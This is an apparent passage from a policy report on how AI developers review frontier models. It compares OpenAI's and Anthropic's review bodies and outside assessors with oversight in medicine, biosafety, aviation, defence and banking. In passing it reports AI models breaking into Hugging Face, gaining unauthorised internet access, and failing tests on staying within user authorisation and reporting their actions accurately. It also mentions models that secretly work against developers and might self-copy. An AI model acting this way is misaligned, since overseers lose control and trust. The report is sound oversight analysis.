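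More expertise might have helped here. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of OpenAI's models. It also reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly blocked safety experts whom Toner and McCauley wanted to add to the board, including Ajeya Cotra, and that the board was deadlocked for a year over whom to appoint. An automated digest is a weak source for such a serious claim. If it is correct, the board lacked expertise because it did not have the authority to appoint members over management's objections.

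Campbell worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience in AI safety than those they replaced. OpenAI has since narrowed that gap by appointing Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who both know the field well. Outsiders still have little basis for judging the dispute, because the investigation after Altman's return produced no public report. thezvi concluded from the New Yorker's account that the investigation had covered only narrow questions of possible criminality.

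### How would anyone know that the SAG had been overruled?

OpenAI's leadership can reject the SAG's advice, but the company doesn't publish that advice. If the group recommended delaying a model and the CEO released it anyway, the public would probably find out only from a leak or a lawsuit. The Indian test is one of the few reported cases in which a company used a model against advice, and uncovering the details took an investigation with more than 100 interviews.

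As a result, outsiders can't tell how often leaders overrule their reviewers. A long record of agreement could mean that executives respect the SAG, or that the group avoids recommendations it expects the CEO to reject. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many times each year its leadership departed from the SAG's advice, even without naming the models.

### Teams that OpenAI closed

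When OpenAI closed its safety teams, it reduced the supply of knowledge and test methods that reviewers rely on. Critics often cite the closures as evidence that the company has dismantled its checks, but most of these teams did research and had no say over releases, so closing them didn't remove a review body.

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in 2023, worked on keeping AI systems aligned with human values and under human control. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

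Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Few AI researchers knew more about the subject than Leike and Sutskever, but they couldn't make the company keep its promise about the team's budget.

OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in 2024. Campbell, a former member, testified that the team had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, especially the risk that a few companies would control most of it. OpenAI offered members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue this work. She thought it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done". Campbell was Musk's witness, but she testified that his company, xAI, probably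 had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

A third team, Mission Alignment, closed in February 2026. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and has since left the company.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team is closer to the review process, because it tested models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, which had covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

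Both sides say that different senior staff are responsible for different dangers, such as biology and hacking. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides mostly disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

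TNW argued that the old team "owned" the decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that people inside product teams now made it. That overstates the old team's authority, since it only prepared evidence for the SAG and the leadership. OpenAI's reply also weakens the concern about product teams, since a biosecurity lead who reports to the head of safety has some distance from the people planning a launch.

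Dividing the work can help because a central team's warnings may pile up without reaching the engineers who could act on them. Specialists who work next to the people building a model may also notice a problem sooner. The main risk is that nobody looks at how dangers combine. For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking and at AI research, but able to use both to copy itself onto outside computers. With separate leads, the SAG may be the first group to see all the results together, and it would have to notice the connection from their reports.

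The timing looked bad, because OpenAI reorganised the team only weeks after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face and while it was preparing to go public. But about a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, its most valuable new model. The company could still reach an unwelcome finding after the reorganisation.

The frequent staff changes may do more damage than the new structure. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in July. A new leader needs time to learn which tests are unreliable and which past warnings nobody followed up. Five months is barely enough to see one major model through its review.

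### Google's council and Meta's automated reviews

In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI, then cancelled it about a week later, before it had done any work. Thousands of employees had objected to one member, the president of a conservative research institute, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The council was never going to approve or block models, but its existence depended entirely on Google, which chose to end it instead of replacing her.

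Meta has kept its risk reviews but is automating some of them. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the risks new features pose to privacy and to users. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

This could be an improvement if it frees experts from routine forms and the software sorts the cases well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta assesses 1,000 features, 20 of which carry a serious risk, and the system sends 100 to human experts. If it recognises 90% of the serious cases, the experts will see 18 of the 20. If it recognises half, 10 risky features will pass without human review. The experts would keep their knowledge and authority but would never learn that those 10 existed. Most of these reviews concern ordinary products,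 not dangerous capabilities, though a developer could sort its models in the same way.

### When development did stop

Companies also slowed down for safety several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra and paused one kind of training for two weeks. TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

OpenAI called two more halts in September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, as it later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In the same period, it halted the release of a new model whose safety tests had fallen short. The concerns included whether the model did only what a user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately.

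Several scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the release. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate it. Fazl Barez of Oxford was also pleased, but he wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision and thought such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process.

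On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The public does not know whether an internal reviewer had asked for it.

These decisions were expensive, and they are good evidence that leaders sometimes act on safety concerns, but much weaker evidence that a review body could force them to. An executive who agrees with the reviewers will stop a model whether or not the reviewers have any formal power. To find out whether the reviewers' authority works, outsiders would need a case in which reviewers stopped a model that the leadership wanted to continue.

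The two delays that Kolter described in court are the clearest public evidence of a review body changing a release. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) met no resistance, so its power against a determined CEO remains untested. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified for the defence and said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

### Was it expertise or authority that they lacked?

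For each case, the table gives what the reviewers or researchers lacked and whether better experts would probably have changed the outcome.

| Case | What they lacked | Would better experts have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Power over Microsoft | No |
| GPT-4's unapproved features, 2022 | A direct line from the DSB to the directors | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Sole control over exemptions | No |
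| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Support from staff, and a specific danger to point to | Possibly |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Time | Only slightly |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Control over its promised computing power | No |
| Preparedness, 2026 | Stable leadership | No |

These cases point heavily towards a lack of authority, in a broad sense that includes not being told about a decision or not having time to prepare for it. But such problems are also more likely to become public than mistakes in judging evidence. A former executive can testify that the CEO misled her, and a journalist can report that a company skipped a review, but people are unlikely to sue or call a reporter because a committee misread the results of a biology test. The failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 became public only because the company's models did something that outsiders noticed.

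The DSB also might not have caught much even if everyone had obeyed it. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If its methods were that rough in 2022, the DSB might have approved the Indian test after a quick look, in which case Microsoft would have followed the rules without making people in India much safer.

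## How have expert review committees done in other fields?

Hospitals, laboratories, aircraft makers, armed forces and banks have relied on expert reviewers for decades, often under stricter rules than any AI company faces. Reviewers have caught serious problems when they examined the original evidence and could delay the work until someone answered their questions. In several of the worst failures, people with the right expertise were available but didn't look, didn't speak up or couldn't make anyone listen.

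| Field | Who does the reviewing | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research on people (US) | At least five people, including a scientist, a non-scientist and an outsider | Any study the rules cover |
| Research with engineered organisms (US) | At least five people with relevant expertise between them, including two outsiders | Experiments the rules cover |
| Airliner design (US, when the 737 MAX was approved) | The regulator, and company engineers acting on its behalf | Approval of the design |
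| Safety of the RAF's Nimrod (before 2009) | A defence ministry project team, with an independent adviser | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Risk models in banks (US) | People with the skill, independence and standing to challenge the model | Use of the model, if managers back them |

### Medical research: three boards and one fake device

An institutional review board decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people. US rules require at least five members with varied backgrounds, qualified to review the kind of research the board handles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least one member must work mainly in science and one outside it, and one must have no connection to the institution, even through a close relative. Members can't take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest. If the board lacks knowledge of a subject, it may invite specialists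 to help, but they can't vote.

The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Even a small hospital's board therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can only make recommendations.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a test of three private review boards by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Investigators made up a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery, then asked the boards to approve a trial of the device. It resembled several devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as posing a significant risk.

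Two of the boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. One noticed that the application mentioned animal tests and wanted the results. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions, and one of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board concluded that the device was "probably very safe" and approved the trial unanimously after minor edits. It also accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although a search of the FDA's public database would have found no record of it.

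All three boards worked under the same rules, and the application was bad enough that two of them recognized its problems. Those two asked for the evidence behind it. The third could have searched a database without any more medical knowledge if it had been in the habit of checking.

The test is poor evidence of how often boards fail. GAO chose boards that asked for little initial paperwork, and these may have been more careless than most. Even if it had picked boards at random, one failure among three boards would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

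Its other findings are more worrying, because they suggest that legally required qualifications for AI reviewers would do little if nobody checked them. The investigators also set up a review board of their own, with a mailbox for an office, no medical expertise and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board online, then approved an application from the fake device company that named the board as its reviewer. Officials told Kutz that they didn't check whether such applications were factual. The law required them to consider whether the boards were adequate, but the responsible director said that would take more staff.

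The board that approved the device, Coast IRB, closed later in 2009. Since 2020, most federally funded studies that run at more than one US site have had to use a single board, which avoids repeated reviews but leaves no second board to catch a mistake. Private boards have also merged, and GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* traces how several became one company, Advarra. A large company can afford more specialists, but it also has more customers to please.

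Nobody has a good count of the injuries that medical review boards have prevented, because nobody can observe the injuries that a blocked study would have caused. These boards have an easier job than an AI committee in several ways. Most of the risk in a trial falls on volunteers who have agreed to it, and medicine has long experience of comparing a treatment's risks with its benefits. Doctors can also stop a trial after the first injuries, whereas a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

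### Biosafety: taking the hardest cases away from the institution

US research institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have a biosafety committee if they work with engineered genetic material. The committee needs at least five members who together have expertise in the technology and can judge its risks. Two must come from outside the institution.

There is little evidence on whether members know enough, partly because outsiders have found it easier to check whether a committee meets than whether it understands what it approves. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that some rarely or never met. Because outsiders had a right to request records, the group was later able to help reveal that Texas A&M University had failed to report that a researcher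 had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in its laboratory. The government suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million penalty the following year.

NIH now wants to replace the rules, which date back almost 50 years. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards, reduce bureaucracy for low-risk research and strengthen the committees. According to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026), institutions currently register their committee with NIH and report changes to its membership every year. Under the draft, a senior representative would give a written assurance that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. NIH would no longer collect the list of members, but institutions would have to keep a current one on their websites.

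Anyone could then look up whether a committee overseeing work on viruses included a virologist, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the SAG. The change would also shift some of the checking from NIH to the public, who could be misled by false information like the convincing website of GAO's fake board.

A separate set of rules covers dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse. The government had a new policy ready in 2024. On 5 May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

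The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could give a biological agent certain hazardous properties and seriously harm society. Each scientist must state in writing whether a project qualifies, and each institution must set up a body to review the question. A project that might qualify can get federal money only after an independent outside body clears it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Agencies had 90 days to create the outside body.

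The government therefore kept the local reviewers but took decisions about the most dangerous research away from them. This was reasonable because a university may have no specialist in the virus concerned, and it could lose a grant if its own reviewers object.

The policy also demands more judgement than the rules it replaced. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules centred on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one focuses on the consequences of the research. An administrator can check whether a microbe is on a list, but predicting what an experiment might produce requires understanding the experiment, and two experts may disagree. AI companies' capability thresholds already call for this kind of prediction.

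In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that research flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. By then, some projects had been waiting for more than a year. The government could impose that delay because it was paying for the work. It has no such leverage over an AI company that raises its money from investors and fears that a rival will get ahead. Many known pathogens also have established containment levels, so a biosafety officer can look up how to handle a familiar virus, but reviewers of an AI model have no comparable reference.

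### Boeing: reviewers who never saw the whole system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check parts on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that controls the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019,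 and the two crashes killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA's engineers knew how to analyse flight controls, but Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete system.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that at least four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test result, but found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the agency.

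The investigators also obtained an internal survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had the expertise and formally worked for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers.

After the first crash, the FAA had to judge the remaining risk. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The analysts had given a clear warning, and more expertise in estimating crashes would not have helped the agency decide how many were acceptable.

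In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and barred managers from interfering with those employees' work. But in February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing's new arrangements still left room for retaliation against these employees.

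The safety record of US passenger airlines suggests that company engineers can review their own employer's products. The airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, and manufacturers' employees had helped to approve many of the aircraft they flew. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit, so the record doesn't prove that the reviews worked, but it makes it unlikely that they were worthless. Company reviewers seem to do well on familiar technology and worse on a new feature that changes late in development. Most questions about dangerous capabilities are more like reviewing the new feature.

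The FAA's review also helped once the agency took a more direct role. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and made Boeing redesign MCAS to compare two sensors before the plane could return to service. An AI company needs no such approval to release a model. Aviation engineers also have a numerical target: a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard includes no similar number for its reviewers to calculate.

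### The Nimrod: a signature without reading

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, which was meant to find hazards like this one.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who reviewed the disaster for the British government in 2009, found failures at each stage. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The defence ministry's project team accepted the work without examining it properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Many people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was "safe anyway",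 so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Reviewers needed engineering knowledge to see why the duct was dangerous, but not to ask how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave's findings also show that independence achieves little by itself. QinetiQ was a separate company with plenty of aviation engineers, and its signature made the safety case look better checked than it was. The signature added almost no evidence, like that of the evaluator in the earlier example who signs whatever the first one signs.

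Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the teams that buy and run the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, whose review of a fatal Nimrod crash had called for an independent regulator, also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. His advice is useful for AI companies, which can easily produce hundreds of pages about a single model.

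But a good safety case is harder to write for a frontier model than for an old aircraft. Engineers could open up a Nimrod and look at the duct, and they already knew what happens when fuel touches hot metal. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and list everything it might do. A company may also take comfort from its previous model having caused no disaster, much as people assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The company's reassurance is weaker, since the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

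### Banks: the idea of effective challenge

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose, and a faulty model can hide a dangerous bet. In April 2011 US regulators advised banks to expose their models to effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to change a decision. The text appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which adopted it in 2017. It explains each condition:

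- **Competence.** Reviewers need the technical knowledge and modelling skill to analyse the model and criticise it.
- **Incentives.** These are stronger when the reviewers are separate from the developers, and when pay and company culture support criticism.
- **Influence.** This comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation, and the support of senior managers.

Banks can't make up for one missing condition with more of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing a serious flaw, a 90% chance of reporting it once noticed, and a 20% chance of then persuading managers to act. The bank has about a 16% chance of fixing the flaw (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Hiring a reviewer who notices 99% of serious flaws would raise that only to 18%, while giving the original reviewer enough influence to persuade managers 80% of the time would raise it to 65%.

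JPMorgan Chase provided a costly example within a year of the guidance. Its Chief Investment Office had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will default. The bank limited such bets using value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012, the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million value-at-risk limit for four days in a row.

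The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the bank raised the limit to $140 million for the rest of the month instead of ordering the traders to reduce their positions. Meanwhile, the office sought approval for a new model that would produce lower risk estimates. A trading manager told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

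JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was responsible for checking such models, found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them. It still approved the model on 30 January without setting deadlines for the repairs, and nobody completed them. The estimated risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which let the traders take on more risk. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion.

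The reviewers knew enough to find real flaws, so the main failure was their lack of influence. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found no evidence that they had asked why the new model cut the estimate so dramatically, a question that required no mathematics. Even the model's developer said "wow" when investigators showed him the drop. The bank's regulator had received copies of internal emails about the change and did not ask about it either.

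Risk officers inside the investment office were no more forceful. After regulators raised concerns about independence, the bank had the office's senior risk officer report to the bank's chief risk officer instead of the head of the office. When investigators asked him whether this had made a practical difference, he replied, "Not really." An AI company could similarly move its safety staff to a new part of the organisation without making it any easier for them to oppose a launch.

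Banks can soon find out whether a risk model is wrong, whereas predictions about biological attacks can't be checked so early. Over 60 trading days, losses should exceed a correct value-at-risk figure on about 3 days. If the real risk were twice the estimate, and gains and losses followed the usual bell curve, losses would exceed the figure on about 12 days, so a reviewer could see within three months that something was wrong. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months to allow this check, but it skipped that step.

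On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It also treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation, which fits what happened at JPMorgan. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

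The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For now, the best-developed US standard for challenging a model doesn't apply to the models that frontier AI companies build, even when a bank uses them.

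### What the successful reviews had in common

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records of any internal review. The Navy created it after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. The Navy has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better technology and training probably explain part of the improvement.

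SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, divides power among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. A third group checks that the required evidence exists and that everyone has followed the rules. The reviewers are Navy insiders who know the submarines well, but the manager can't overrule them to meet a deadline. The programme also has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of the submarine and help it recover if water gets in.

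In the other fields too, reviews worked when reviewers could examine the evidence directly and withhold approval. The two medical boards that rejected the fake device asked for original documents and could withhold approval until they had them. The FAA got MCAS redesigned when it examined the software itself and kept the aircraft grounded. Reviewers have far more leverage to get a problem fixed before approval than after it, but the reviewers at JPMorgan let traders use the model before anyone had made the repairs they asked for.

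Successful reviews also depended on someone checking whether the reviewers had done their job. SUBSAFE has regular audits. The Sunshine Project could request biosafety committees' minutes. GAO's fake board could operate because the health department accepted its claims without checking them. At an AI company, internal auditors who report to the board of directors could check the reviewers' work.

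Reviewers' access to information deserves more emphasis than the bank regulators gave it. The regulators set three conditions, which correspond to expertise, independence and authority, but they assumed that reviewers would be informed. The FAA's experience with MCAS shows that review can fail when reviewers are not.

AI companies can copy most of these arrangements, but the other fields also had settled expertise to draw on. Naval engineers can calculate the pressure on a hull at a given depth, surgeons know the common complications of an operation, and a bank can compare a forecast with its actual losses. When reviewers disagreed, they could usually appeal to an accepted method. Authorities had more trouble when no such method existed. For example, nobody could predict the results of some experiments, and the US government responded by pausing that research. An AI company could give its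 reviewers the same veto as the Navy's technical authority, but they would often have to use it without an agreed standard for what is safe.

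## Would outside assessors do better?

Outside assessors are harder for a company to control than its own committee, and one has shown that a developer's public report was more confident than its private one. But the assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI need those companies' permission to be there, and none of them can stop a model. A government agency could have that power, and members of Congress have drafted three proposals to create one, none of which has become law.

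| Outside assessor | Expertise | Independence | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Testing AI models, including their use in AI research | Takes no payment, but some staff have friends at AI companies | Close to an employee's | Can publish its conclusions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models | Varies between the four | Chosen models, records and staff | Can publish within limits and appeal to a board committee |
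| Frontier AI auditors (proposed) | Would need teams from several fields | Depends on who pays | Would increase with the level of assurance | None, unless a law, customer or insurer demands an audit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong in hacking, with help from government specialists | No commercial stake in a release | Depends on the companies' cooperation | Can advise and publish |
| New US regulator (proposed) | Would have to recruit it | No commercial stake in a release | Would have the law behind it | Could block a model |

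### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded assessors in September 2026 and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

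Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

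METR published its first findings from this access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

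Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed how far they depended on material it couldn't show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies removed nothing important beyond what the report pointed out. That exercise concerned misaligned agents. The speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret, so outsiders may find it hardest to publish their evidence on the danger that most interests competitors.

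The access was most clearly useful when METR compared two versions of the same report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain at less than double. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under double, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered it plausible that the true gain was more than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

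That small difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Noticing that one version was more confident than the other required permission to read both, but no rare expertise.

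METR has found other weaknesses in Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the same danger did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A member of METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An internal review body should catch these kinds of errors, but the company's own process had missed them.

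Embedded assessors can still report too late. METR's judgement on the July models came out 113 days after the date it covered, about as long as developers typically take between major releases. Anthropic may have heard the conclusions earlier, but they were already out of date when the public got them. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas a bank supervisor has the legal power to give a bank orders.

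### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November, give the assessors much less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

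| Assessor | What it examines | How the work is set up |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later the company's monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
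| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

None of these projects examines whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident, but this programme will add no scrutiny of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) rulings on biology, which outsiders find hardest to check.

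The terms also leave OpenAI with a lot of control. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought conversations with staff mattered because "They tell you what you're missing", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

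A further rule lets Apollo publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep an insider's warning out of a report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo can find the evidence elsewhere. Apollo may at least tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

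OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication, though Apollo says the company can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a stricter limit and may not publish results about any model that only OpenAI's staff can use, though it will study at least one. The model that did most of the hacking in July had not been released either, so this limit could keep the public from learning what assessors find about that kind of model.

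Under the most promising term, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board, and can take a dispute about access or publication directly to the committee. The SSC can delay a model but has relied on executives to tell it what the tests found. Transluce's report will give the directors information that the executives didn't write. Two of the directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, know enough about the subject to question the report closely.

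Goodfire's position is less clear. It studies how models work internally, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

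Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside assessors need to work inside AI companies. It points out that outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final version, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedded evaluators, since it wants to do the work, but it is right about the incident, because that mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to launch.

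### What an audit would add

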